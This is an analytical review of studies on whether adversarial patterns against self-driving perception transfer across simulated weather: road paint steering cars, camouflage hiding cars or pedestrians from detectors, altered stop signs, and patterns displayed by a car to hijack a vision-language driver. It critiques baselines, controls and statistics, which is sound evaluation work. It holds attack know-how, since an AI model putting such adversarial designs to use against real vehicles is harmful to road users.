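A few roads can apparently change the averages a great deal, though the evidence is indirect. For the single coloured rectangle at sunset, the gradient method scored at least as high as Bayesian optimisation in 36 of the 40 scenarios (90%). Its average was still slightly lower, so its losses on the other four roads must have outweighed its gains on the 36. Many of the 36 were presumably ties. A tie counts in the gradient method's favour even if both patterns scored zero, so the percentages of this kind in the tables, which run from 75% to 93% at sunset, are not success rates.

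Average retention is a poor guide to how a given attack will perform. The paper follows one pattern through every weather, a set of four rectangles on a road where the car should drive straight on. In the revised version of the paper, the pattern sent the car sharply to the left at clear noon, in rain and at sunset, and into another car when there was traffic. It failed under cloud, even though cloud had the highest average retention in the main results. In the first version, the corresponding pattern worked under cloud and failed only at sunset, which Yang and colleagues noted looked least like noon. The Bayesian pattern for the same road had little effect on the car's path in any weather.

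Neither version reports a standard deviation or a confidence interval. The supplements add the empty-road penalties and the path deviations, but they do not break down the results for the target conditions by road type. So it is unclear whether the losses at sunset were spread over all roads or fell mainly on the straight ones, which were already the hardest to attack at noon.

The simulator adds some noise. *CARLA 0.8.2* (felipecode, 2018), the announcement of the release on which the attack software was built, reports three runs of the standard driving benchmark with the same driver. In unfamiliar weather, the driver averaged 4.1 kilometres between collisions with static objects, with a standard deviation of 1.9 kilometres across runs. Its success rate at reaching the destination through traffic was 78%, with no measurable spread. Collisions are evidently the noisier measure, and they account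 for most of the points in an infraction penalty.

The announcement names two causes. Textures do not always load at the same moment, which slightly changes the camera image, and pedestrians do not behave identically from run to run. In one pair of drives with the same machine and the same random seeds, the images stayed nearly the same for 20 seconds. Then one pedestrian walked into another, the car had to wait, and the two drives differed from then on.

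Averaging over 400 drives removes much of this noise, so the drop from 6.65 to 4.37 is unlikely to be due to chance variation in traffic alone. Differences of a few tenths of a point or less, such as the 0.15 that separates the first version's three target conditions, are too small to interpret without a measure of spread. The relevant sample size for judging how far the results extend to other roads is the 40 scenarios, because more drives on the same roads would not settle that question.

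### Three kinds of daylight

In the first version, Yang and colleagues describe their attacks as "robust to unforeseen variations in weather and visibility". The results support a modest form of this claim, because average penalties stayed well above the zero that the unattacked car scored at noon, in every condition tested and with every number of rectangles. But the three new conditions all have daylight, and none includes dense fog.

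CARLA, the simulator, limited the choice of weather conditions. Its old settings page lists no preset for fog or night. *CARLA 0.9.8 release* (sergi-e, 2020) announced a fog control and a night mode with working street lamps only in March 2020. Boloor and colleagues had added their painted canvas to the 2018 release and would have had to rebuild it to use it in the newer one.

The old CARLA weather presets allowed harder tests. They included soft, medium and hard rain at both noon and sunset, and "rainy noon" does not specify which level of rain produced the 79%. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Structure* lists soft rain at sunset among the standard benchmark's six test conditions. Yang and colleagues tested rain and a low sun separately. Multiplying the two ratios (0.79 × 0.66, or about 52%) would be a guess at their joint effect, because a low sun on a wet road produces glare that neither condition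 produces alone. That glare could hide the rectangles, the lane markings or both.

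## Is the attack or the weather causing the failures?

Drives with Yang and colleagues' five-rectangle patterns averaged 4.37 penalty points at sunset, but the patterns may not have caused all of them. A low sun can hide lane markings from a camera, so a driving system that makes no mistakes at noon might leave its lane at sunset even on a road without the patterns. A test that runs only the attacked scene counts such mistakes as successes for the attack.

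Attributing every collision during an attack to the attack can overstate its effect. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli tested a camera-based driver on four routes, with 30 drives per route, in weather ranging from clear noon to soft rain at sunset. One of the attacks digitally shifted and rotated the camera images as the car drove. The car collided in 18 of the 120 drives under this attack, compared with 19 without any attack.

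Most of these collisions happened on a single route with several turns, where the researchers suspect bad weather played a part. The car crashed there in 13 of 30 drives with no attack and in 11 under the image-shifting attack. A stronger attack, HopSkipJump, raised the number to 26, so about half of those collisions would have happened without it.

### Subtracting the baseline

The remedy is to run every scene in every weather without the pattern as well, and to subtract the result:

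net effect = attacked score − unattacked baseline, both in the same condition

net transfer = net effect in the target condition / net effect in the source condition

If a high score means good driving, as with CARLA's driving score, the subtraction runs the other way round.

Yang and colleagues' car had a baseline of zero at clear noon, but they published no baseline for sunset. Net transfer at sunset therefore depends on a number that readers have to assume:

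| Assumed sunset baseline | Net effect at sunset | Net effect at noon | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.37 | 6.65 | 66% |
| 1 point | 3.37 | 6.65 | 51% |
| 2 points | 2.37 | 6.65 | 36% |

Even infrequent accidents can produce such baselines. One 8-point crash with an oncoming car in every eight drives gives an average of 1 point, and one in every four gives 2.

The true baseline was probably towards the low end, because the driver had trained at clear sunset. But even in familiar weather it failed about one in six trips on its developers' hardest task, so it would probably have failed on at least one of the 40 roads at sunset.

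The team's choice of roads makes the problem worse. They kept only scenarios in which the unattacked car committed no offences at noon, which fixes the noon baseline at zero but doesn't limit the baselines in other weather. Suppose a driver fails on 10% of roads in every kind of weather, but on different roads each time. If the researchers remove the roads where it fails at noon, its failure rate on the rest is 0% at noon and still about 10% at sunset. Sunset then looks harder than noon, although the driver is equally good in both. Because the noon baseline is zero, any baseline error can only make the raw retention ratio too high.

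It is better to choose the roads with one set of drives and then measure the baseline in every condition with a new set. Keeping only roads that were clean in all four conditions would not fully solve the problem, because some of them would have been clean by luck, and it would also restrict the test to easy roads.

Subtracting the failure rate without the attack from the rate with it also has a weakness, because it assumes that damage from the weather and damage from the attack add up. If glare sends the car off the road before it reaches the pattern, the pattern can't affect the result. Suppose the unattacked car fails on 8 of 40 roads at sunset and the attacked car fails on 24, including the same 8. Subtraction shows that the attack adds 16 failures, which raises the overall failure rate by 40 percentage points. But the unattacked car could manage only 32 of the roads, so the attack caused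 failures on 50% of the roads where the car would otherwise have coped. Readers can compute both figures if a study publishes its results road by road.

There is also a question that the unattacked baseline can't answer, which is whether the pattern had to be optimised at all. Perhaps any bright rectangle on a wet road would upset the driver. A random-pattern control, with paint of similar size and colour in an arbitrary arrangement, splits the net effect into two parts:

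attacked − baseline = (attacked − random pattern) + (random pattern − baseline)

The first bracket is the effect of the optimisation, and the second is the effect of arbitrary paint. Both matter for safety, but only the first can help show whether a search carried out at noon finds weaknesses that persist in other weather.

Yang and colleagues did not report either control separately for each weather condition, though they had some of the noon data from the 400 random patterns that began each Bayesian search. The missing drives would not have taken much simulation time. Running two controls on 40 roads in four conditions, with ten drives each, would take 3,200 drives. At the 20 to 40 seconds per drive that Boloor and colleagues reported, that is 18 to 36 hours, while the Bayesian search took 7 to 25 hours for a single road.

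### How much harm does weather do by itself?

Several studies from 2026 measured the effect of weather without an attack. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained camera-based driving models in a narrow set of conditions and tested them in closed loop in others, using VISTA, a simulator that builds its views from recordings of real drives. Performance fell by 31% on average from day to night, but by only about 7% from dry weather to rain.

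Individual drivers differ widely from these averages. A plain convolutional network completed every test drive in its training conditions but only about 41% after a single change, averaged over several kinds of change. A driver that used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model, completed 92% of its drives when the only change was from day to night. So researchers have to measure the baseline on the driver they attack.

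The same experiments give a reason to be careful about subtracting the weather's effect to find the attack's. Moving from the countryside to a city lowered performance by about 31%, as did moving from day to night, but making both changes together lowered it by only about 29%. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. Since the effects of ordinary scene changes don't simply add up, there is little reason to expect the effects of an attack and a storm to do so.

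Replaying the same road layouts in different weather isolates the effect of weather better than testing different roads in each condition. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 76 roadwork layouts in CARLA and ran each on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. SimLingo, a recent camera-only driver, had driving scores of 60.1, 59.8 and 57.9 in these conditions, respectively. TransFuser++, which also has a laser scanner, scored poorly in all three, but slightly better in fog and storm (26.5 and 26.4) than on a clear day (25.2). Among the four drivers, the largest drop from clear day to stormy night was 6.8 points.

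A related benchmark, *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026), seems to show a far larger effect for the same driver. SimLingo hit fixed parts of the scene on 6 of 34 routes on clear days (18%) and on 16 of 33 on stormy nights (48%). But the benchmark apparently divides its 100 scenarios among the three kinds of weather, so the stormy nights may simply have had harder roadworks. The results for LEAD, a driver that uses laser and radar as well as cameras, are some evidence against that explanation. On the same routes, its rate was lower on stormy nights (21%) than on clear days (26%). The paper concludes that bad weather affects camera-only drivers more. That is plausible, but separating the effect of the weather from that of the routes would require replaying the same routes in each kind of weather.

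Matched comparisons are becoming more common in tests of driving models. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), the Fail2Drive benchmark pairs ordinary routes with versions that change only one targeted factor. Leading driving models' success rates fell by 22.8% on average across these pairs. An attack study could use the same design, changing only the adversarial pattern within each pair and using a separate set of pairs for each kind of weather.

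For detectors, the effect of weather can be larger still. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on photographs from clear days and tested them on photographs taken in bad weather or darkness. Relative to clear days, mean average precision fell by:

| Condition | Fall across the five detectors | Fall for cars only |
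|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0% to 3% | 0% to 11% |
| Snow | 16% to 24% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Rain | 19% to 35% | 6% to 15% |
| Night | 50% to 63% | 22% to 34% |

The bad-weather photographs came from a different dataset, so differences in location and camera may explain some of the decline. Rare objects also weigh heavily in the overall figures, because precision for each class counts equally. Precision for buses fell by 77% to 88% at night, but the night set contained only 57 buses. The right baseline for an attack that tries to hide cars is the decline for cars alone, which was much smaller. The formula also records any improvement as a fall of 0%, so the figures don't show that some detectors did slightly better in fog than on clear days.

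Across these results, the effect of weather alone ranges from nothing to more than half of the score, so a study of attacks can't safely use a baseline measured with a different driver, object or simulator.

### A random texture that hid a car at night

*ALLUDE*, the system for testing adversarial textures in Unreal Engine 5, provides one of the few experiments with both controls in every kind of weather. Phute and colleagues covered a simulated Audi e-tron with six different textures and rendered it in nine conditions. A fixed, slightly raised camera viewed the car, and a detector called DETR tried to find it. The textures were:

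- ordinary car paint, as the unattacked baseline
- random noise, as the random-pattern control
- CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, three published camouflages that their developers had optimised against other detectors (for RAUCA, in varied weather)
- a new texture that the team optimised against DETR at clear noon, from the same camera position.

None of the textures changed between conditions. The scores are average precision for the car, so 1 means that the detector found it reliably and 0 means that the texture hid it completely:

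| Condition | Ordinary paint | Random noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | New texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
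| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CAMOU hid the car from the detector in the dark but not by day. The detector found the ordinarily painted car in all nine conditions, so darkness alone did not hide it. But random noise hid the car as completely as CAMOU at night and almost as well at dusk, so CAMOU's success in the dark is no evidence that its optimisation achieved anything there. In heavy fog, random noise hid the car better than CAMOU, which left it visible to the detector.

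The unattacked baseline would not have revealed this, because it rules out only the weather acting alone. The weather could still make the detector vulnerable to any unusual surface. Perhaps the detector recognises a dim car from a few remaining cues, such as its outline and the sheen of its paint, and noise destroys enough of them to make it miss the car. The perfect scores for ordinary paint don't show how close the detector came to failing. The team also used the detector's own boxes for the plain car as the correct answers, which makes a high score for ordinary paint easier to reach.

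The noise control also limits the evidence for the two strongest textures. Phute and colleagues describe the new texture's effect as weather-invariant, and it did hide the car in all nine conditions. At noon and in light and medium fog, noise had no effect, so the choice of texture accounts for the entire drop in score from 1 to 0. In light rain, it accounts for about half. At dusk, at night, in medium and heavy rain and in heavy fog, noise alone lowered the score to 0.10 or less, so an optimised texture could lower it very little further. The results therefore show an advantage over noise in four of the nine conditions for the new texture, and in the same four for RAUCA.

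FCA had no effect at noon and did worse than noise in light rain, but it hid the car in light and medium fog, where noise had no effect. The texture therefore had a real effect in fog, although its developers did not design it for fog in particular. A retention ratio can't be calculated for FCA because it would require dividing by the effect at noon, which was zero.

In these tests, the attacks weakened when the camera moved, not when the weather changed. Phute and colleagues write in their summary that both changes degraded every attack, but in their table no texture was less effective in any other weather condition than it was at noon. The new texture had been perfect from the camera position for which the team optimised it, but it did worse than noise when the camera moved. It scored 0.78 against 0.64 for noise when the camera flew over the car at noon, and 0.76 against 0.70 when the camera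 circled the car closely. RAUCA still beat noise in both cases, with 0.55 and 0.59.

The experiment used one car, one detector and apparently a single noise texture. The camera was fixed, so the 48 frames in each condition are nearly identical, which may be why so many scores are exactly 0 or 1. Several noise textures, matched to the attacks in brightness and colour, would make a stronger control. The experiment also involved no driving, so the results show what the random-pattern control can uncover, but they don't provide a correction for Yang and colleagues' results on painted roads.

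### When each attack gets its own weather

Weather seems to matter little in another experiment from the same paper. Phute and colleagues tested 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations of object and scene, weather, camera path, detector and optimisation method, chosen so that every option appeared about equally often. For each combination, they optimised a new texture and scored it in the same weather.

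An attack succeeded if it brought the object's average precision below 0.5. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and measured how much worse the fit became when they left out each factor:

| Factor | Contribution to the fit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Optimisation method | 2% | 0.51 |
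| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

This does not contradict the table of fixed textures, because here each texture was tuned and used in the same weather. An attacker who tunes a texture for fog and uses it in fog may do as well as one who tunes and attacks at noon, but the result does not measure how the noon texture would do in fog.

It is also weak evidence that weather makes no difference even to freshly tuned attacks. The team excluded 14 of the 100 combinations because the detector could not find the object even without an attack. That left 86 attacks across nine kinds of weather, fewer than ten each on average, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The researchers themselves say the design does not isolate weather.

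Excluding the 14 cases was right for measuring attacks. Texture attacks succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 cases, or 47%. Counting every undetected object as a success would have given 54 out of 100. The difference is large for benches, because the detector missed six of the ten before any attack. But the exclusions also remove the cases in which the weather or the camera path had the strongest effect, so the attack results should appear alongside the number of exclusions in each kind of weather.

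The definition of success still has a smaller version of this problem. An object that scored 0.45 without an attack would stay in the sample, and the attack on it would count as successful even if the texture did nothing. The paper's other measure avoids this by requiring the score to fall at least 0.10 below the score without an attack. By that measure, 62 of the 86 textures had an effect.

### Clothing that hides pedestrians in fog and darkness

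The baseline also affects how to interpret the results of *AdvSerial*, in which Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. They tested the patterns in five kinds of simulated weather, with the camera looking steeply down from 8 to 12 metres away. The highest attack success rate, the share of cases in which the detector misses the pedestrian, was 79.17%. One pattern reached it on a clear night, and another in both fog and foggy rain.

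The researchers take the strong link with weather as a sign that the patterns suppress the features by which a detector recognises a person. But the detector also missed many more pedestrians in ordinary clothes at night and in fog. Subtracting those gives the net effect for the two patterns that reached the peak, one optimised against the detector YOLO-v2 and the other against D-DETR:

| Share of pedestrians missed | Sunny day | Clear night | Hard rain | Fog | Foggy rain |
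|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 5.6% | 30.6% | 6.9% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| YOLO-v2 pattern | 41.7% | 79.2% | 43.1% | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| Net effect, in points | 36.1 | 48.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| D-DETR pattern | 45.8% | 76.4% | 36.1% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Net effect, in points | 40.3 | 45.8 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 65.3 |

At night, the YOLO-v2 pattern's raw success rate is 1.9 times its rate on a sunny day, but its net effect is only 1.35 times as large. For the D-DETR pattern, the raw ratio is 1.67 and the net ratio is 1.14. Much of the apparent gain at night therefore comes from the darkness. Much less of the peak in foggy rain comes from the weather, since the detector missed only 13.9% of pedestrians there without a pattern. The D-DETR pattern's raw ratio there is 1.73, and its net ratio is still 1.62.

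Subtraction may understate the pattern's effect at night, because the detector already missed 30.6% of pedestrians and a pattern can add at most 69.4 points. If the detector also missed all of those pedestrians when they wore the D-DETR pattern, the pattern hid 66% of the people the detector would otherwise have found at night, considerably more than the 43% it hid on a sunny day.

Neither calculation shows that the optimisation is responsible, because the weather test has no random-pattern control. Huang and colleagues tested plain white, plain grey and random-noise patches separately, without comparing kinds of weather. In that test, YOLO-v2 missed 13% to 17% of pedestrians with those patches and 90% with the optimised pattern, so optimisation clearly mattered in that setting. Given the *ALLUDE* result, however, the noise patch should be tested at night and in fog before anyone credits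 the optimised pattern with the attack's success in those conditions.

The effective sample may also be smaller than the number of images. The team rendered 3,600 images per pattern, 720 for each kind of weather, but nearly all the success rates in the table are multiples of 1/72. For instance, the 30.6% for ordinary clothes at night is 22 out of 72. This suggests that images often came in groups with identical outcomes. With 72 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for that baseline would run from roughly 20% to 41%, and the uncertainty would carry over into every net effect computed from it.

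The team optimised these patterns with randomised lighting and many background photographs, so the patterns have no single source condition. The ratios to a sunny day compare how well the patterns work in different weather, but they are not strictly transfer ratios. The cameras also stand at the roadside and do not steer a car.

### The same test with different outcomes

Even with both controls, driving each scene only once can be misleading, because a simulator may give different results for identical settings. Software testers call such tests flaky. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) lists flakiness among the main obstacles to testing with CARLA. It also notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually places, so two runs with the same traffic setting may have different amounts of traffic without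 the log showing it.

Repeated runs of the same test can differ for reasons other than random traffic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several for a simulated mobile robot, including the physics engine, floating-point rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, image processing, and small delays in the neural network and in communication. If a car reacts a fraction of a second later, its next camera image is slightly different, and in a closed loop the difference can grow.

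Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test. The figures come from different software and tests, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often tests of a painted road in the rain would be flaky.

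Researchers often start the attacked and unattacked runs from the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices. Piazzesi and colleagues did this so that vehicles and pedestrians always started in the same places. The car in each run then faces the same traffic, at least initially. Once the attacked car swerves, other road users may react to it, making the two runs differ. Matched seeds therefore reduce the noise, but repeated runs are still needed.

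Even ten runs of one scene are too few to estimate its crash rate precisely. If a car crashes in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true crash rate is about 7% to 65%. A drop from 6 crashes at noon to 3 at sunset could easily be due to chance.

Averages over many roads are more precise, and here the number of roads usually matters more than the number of repeats. If R is the number of roads and n the number of drives on each, then

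variance of the average = (variance between roads) / R + (variance between repeated drives) / (R × n)

Suppose, as an invented example, that penalties have a standard deviation of 4 points between roads and 3 points between repeated drives on the same road. Driving each of 40 roads once gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 points. Driving each road ten times, for 400 drives in all, reduces the margin only to about ±1.3. Using the same 400 drives on 80 roads, five per road, reduces it to ±0.9. Adding more repeats on the same roads therefore soon stops helping.

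The calculation applies to an average in one kind of weather. A comparison between noon and sunset can do better by using the same roads for both and taking the difference on each road before averaging, so that consistently difficult roads don't distort the result. Mallak and Maalouf compared their drivers this way, with the same routes and seeds and 100 drives in each condition. They also applied the Holm correction, which guards against chance findings across many comparisons. With 18 comparisons, for example, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 18, the next below 0.05 / 17, and so on.

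A bootstrap is the simplest way to get a confidence interval for net transfer, which is a ratio of differences. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu and colleagues used one to compare two drivers across 64 roadwork layouts. They drew 64 layouts at random, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference in driving score, and did this 10,000 times. They kept all weather replays of a layout together because three drives through the same roadworks are not independent evidence. Their best driver led SimLingo by 5.0 points on average, but the interval ran from −2.9 to 13.0, so the lead could be due to the choice of layouts.

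A weather-transfer study could resample its roads in the same way. It would keep each road's attacked, unattacked and random-pattern drives in every condition together, and recompute net transfer for each sample. If the net effect at noon is small, the ratio will vary widely between samples, and it would be better to report the differences in points.

Some testers deal with unstable results by combining simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs tests on two simulators and prioritizes cases where they agree. This makes sense for finding dependable failures, but the simulators may render rain and low sun differently, so disagreement could come from the weather model as well as random noise.

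Others discard flaky tests. The dataset built for the 2022 test-selection method, for example, leaves them out. In a study of weather transfer, that would remove the roads where the car only just keeps to its lane or only just leaves it, which are the roads where a small change in the light is most likely to alter the outcome. A study can keep this information by reporting how often the car fails on each of these roads, with and without the pattern.

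## Why do rain and low sun weaken some attacks?

Yang and colleagues correctly expected their noon patterns to be less effective in other weather, but they did not test why. Weather can interfere at several points between the paint on the road and the steering. Most of the proposed explanations are physically plausible, but very few have been tested directly.

### From the paint to the steering

Paint reflects a fixed share of the red, green and blue light that reaches it, so the colour a camera records depends on the light as well as the paint. Sunlight is nearly white at noon and becomes dimmer and redder near the horizon. Clouds replace it with soft light that casts no sharp shadows. According to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the weather conditions in the original CARLA differ in the position and colour of the sun, the strength and colour of the light from the sky, and the cloud, fog and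 rain.

A film of water on the road acts as a weak mirror that reflects more light at shallow viewing angles. For a camera 1.5 metres above still water, the standard optics formulas give a reflectance of about 63% at a point 20 metres ahead, but only 18% at 5 metres. These numbers are illustrative, since real asphalt is rough and CARLA simplifies how it draws water. They suggest that reflected sky could mostly hide a wet pattern at a distance and then fade as the car approaches. The same would happen to wet lane markings. In Yang and colleagues' tests, rain could even have made the pattern stand out more, if it darkened the asphalt but not the separate painted canvas.

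Next, the air between the road and the camera lowers the contrast, and raindrops add streaks. A camera with automatic exposure then scales the brightness of the whole image. At dusk, it brightens the pattern and the road together and amplifies the noise in both. If a low sun is in view, the camera may darken the whole image to avoid overexposing the sky, which leaves few distinguishable shades on the road.

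The driver that Yang and colleagues attacked receives a cropped, much smaller version of this image, in which each pixel averages about 17 original pixels. Shrinking the image this way largely removes thin rain streaks but preserves broad areas of colour.

The network's response does not necessarily weaken in proportion to the pattern's visibility. If Boloor and colleagues are right that the network partly mistook their painted lines for a kerb, the attack's success in rain depends on whether the paint still looks like a kerb, and rain also changes how real kerbs look. A faded pattern can also keep its full effect if the lane markings have faded more.

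### How fog lowers contrast

The standard model of fog mixes the colour of a surface with the colour of the fog itself:

observed colour = surface colour × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

- The surface colour is what the camera would record in clear air.
- Airlight is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera.
- d is the distance to the surface in metres, and β is the density of the fog per metre.
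- t is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera.

For example, if β is 0.03 per metre and a pattern is 20 metres away, then t = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. If the paint has a brightness of 200, the asphalt 80 and the airlight 180, the camera records the paint as 200 × 0.55 + 180 × 0.45 = 191 and the asphalt as 80 × 0.55 + 180 × 0.45 = 125. The difference between them falls from 120 in clear air to 66, so about 55% of the contrast remains. The airlight adds the same amount to both values, so it doesn't affect the difference.

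Distance matters a great deal, because t falls exponentially:

| Distance to the pattern | Contrast remaining at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 40 metres | 30% |
| 20 metres | 55% |
| 10 metres | 74% |
| 5 metres | 86% |

Fog of this density would therefore delay a painted attack more than block it. The pattern regains most of its contrast as the car gets close, but by then it has fewer frames to change the steering. Lane markings at the same distance lose the same share of their contrast, so the formula alone does not determine whether fog weakens or strengthens the attack.

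The model applies to uniform fog and to light intensities before the camera converts them into pixel values. CARLA's fog setting is not a value of β, so the formula cannot turn "70% fog" into a percentage of contrast.

### When the noon colours are wrong

Yang and colleagues fitted a linear rule at clear noon that predicts how any paint will look on camera. The rule would be wrong at sunset, and an invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose that at noon the camera keeps 60% of each colour channel and adds 30. At sunset, it keeps 50% of the red, 40% of the green and 20% of the blue, and adds 20, 15 and 10. The pattern is a blue rectangle with paint values (60, 120, 220) on asphalt that behaves like grey paint with values (90, 90, 90):

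| Illustrative values (red, green, blue) | Blue rectangle | Asphalt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 66, 102, 162 | 84, 84, 84 | −18, +18, +78 |
| Clear sunset | 50, 63, 54 | 65, 51, 28 | −15, +12, +26 |

At noon, the rectangle stands out mainly in the blue channel, by 78 points, and only a third of that difference is left at sunset. A search that uses the noon rule would still count all 78 points. A red rectangle with values (220, 90, 90) has the same 78-point difference at noon, in the red channel, but keeps 65 points of it at sunset. The loss therefore depends on which colours the search selected.

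Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this explanation, because the search could not change the colour of the single black rectangle. If badly matched colours were the main problem at sunset, the black rectangle should have kept more of its effect than the single coloured one. In the revised version of the paper, the shares kept at sunset were:

| Share of the noon value kept at sunset | Black rectangle | Coloured rectangle |
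|---|---|---|
| Penalty with traffic | 75% | 60% |
| Penalty on empty roads | 39% | 56% |
| Path deviation | 75% | 70% |

The first row fits the explanation, the second contradicts it, and the third shows little difference. Black paint also lost much of its effect, so a poor choice of colour can be at most part of the cause. Dimmer light may be a common factor, because it reduces the difference between asphalt and any paint, including black. In the example above, black paint differs from the asphalt by 54 in every channel at noon and by 45, 36 and 18 at sunset.

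### Heavy rain and a low sun with a newer driver

A more recent paper, *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports failures in similar conditions. It tested JackZebra, an attack in which a car ahead displays patterns that draw the driver behind it off its planned route. The test used one randomly selected route in CARLA, under 14 combinations of weather and light, and targeted SimLingo, a camera-only driver built on a vision-language model. It measured the share of the attacker's route that SimLingo followed.

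SimLingo followed the whole route in 11 of the 14 conditions. The attack fell short in heavy rain at noon, heavy rain at sunset and a cloudy sunset. The researchers attribute the two rain failures to water and rain streaks that obscured the camera image, and to rain between the two cars that hid the details of the pattern. The view was clear at the cloudy sunset, and they attribute that failure to the low sun, which reflected off the back of the attacking car as it turned through an intersection and briefly shifted the pattern's colours.

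The rain explanation is reasonable. In the roadwork tests in *WZPlanner*, SimLingo drove about as well on stormy nights as on clear days, so the storm probably disrupted the attack more than the driving. The attacking car was only about 12 metres ahead, and at that distance haze as dense as in the fog example would leave 70% of the contrast. Streaks and water are therefore a likelier cause than a general loss of contrast.

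The reflection explanation is harder to accept. Clouds normally weaken direct sunlight, so a clear sunset should produce a stronger reflection than a cloudy one. If the 14 conditions were CARLA's 14 standard presets, as their number suggests, they included a clear sunset, and the attack worked there. The clouds may have mattered in some other way, or the run may have failed for an unrelated reason.

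With so few failed attacks, the pattern could be due to chance. In the main experiment, 5 of 39 attacks against SimLingo failed, and the researchers attribute some of that experiment's failures to simulator crashes and the timing of red lights. If every run had that failure rate, three or more failures in 14 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The true rate for this route may be lower, since routes differ in difficulty. The researchers report one score for each condition and mention no unattacked drives for comparison in this test.

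The 11 successes don't show that patterns made in one weather condition work in others either, because Sun and colleagues optimised them against deliberate changes to the background, including weather and light. The attacking car also switched patterns during the drive in response to the victim's behaviour. In the main experiment, SimLingo's steering changed in the intended direction after only 73% of the switches, yet most of the hijackings succeeded. Weather could therefore weaken individual patterns considerably without lowering the route score, whereas a noon pattern painted on the road can't be switched if it fails.

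### When poor visibility helps an attack

A pattern that steers a car has to be visible to work, but fog and darkness can strengthen an attack that hides an object, because they also make the object harder to detect. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined such a case in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors tried to find it. The researchers required an average confidence of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

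Their first 972 runs covered every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with the sign either unobstructed or affected by one of three vehicles. Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects. A second set of 1,056 runs used more extreme weather and more kinds of interference, including a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour. Four of those runs give an idea of how the sign and the weather combined:

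| Stop sign | Weather | Sun altitude | Average confidence at 25.55 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Clear | 75° | 0.40 |
| Altered | Clear | −10° | 0.40 |
| Altered | 71% fog | 10° | 0.02 |
| Ordinary, partly behind a tree | 57% fog, full cloud and rain | 10° | 0.70 |

The alteration was enough to cause a test failure in perfect weather. Lowering the sun made no difference at the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues describe that run as having severe glare from a sun directly ahead, but an altitude of −10° puts the sun below the horizon, and they call the same setting night elsewhere in the paper. The run is therefore weak evidence about glare. Confidence collapsed only in thick fog, which suggests that the fog was the cause, although the sun's height also differed.

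Fog alone probably does not explain the 0.02 score, because the ordinary sign behind the tree scored 0.70 in somewhat thinner fog with much heavier cloud and rain. Measuring how much the alteration contributed would require a run with an ordinary, unobstructed sign in the same 71% fog, which the paper does not describe. The fog mattered much less at close range, as the fog formula would suggest. Confidence in the altered sign passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres in the fog, while in clear weather it fluctuated and settled at a high level only at about 8 metres.

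The detectors in this study did not control the car, and the researchers did not optimise the altered sign for clear noon and then test it in other weather. The result still matters for interpreting transfer scores, because the same fog could lower the score for a painted road pattern and raise it for a disguised stop sign.

### The weather in which the driver trained

The weather in which the driving model was trained may matter as much as the pattern's appearance. According to the page for CARLA's imitation learning code, which runs on version 0.8.2 of the simulator, the released model is the one from Dosovitskiy and colleagues' paper. Its developers held cloudy weather back for testing, so, judging by the names of the weather settings, cloudy noon was the only one of the four conditions in Yang and colleagues' experiment that was new to the model.

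The results give little support to the idea that a driver resists attacks better in familiar weather because it has learned there which features of the road to follow. The patterns did the most damage at clear noon, a familiar condition, though they were also tuned to it. Among the target conditions, the five-rectangle patterns kept the most of their effect under cloud when there was traffic, which fits the idea, but not on empty roads.

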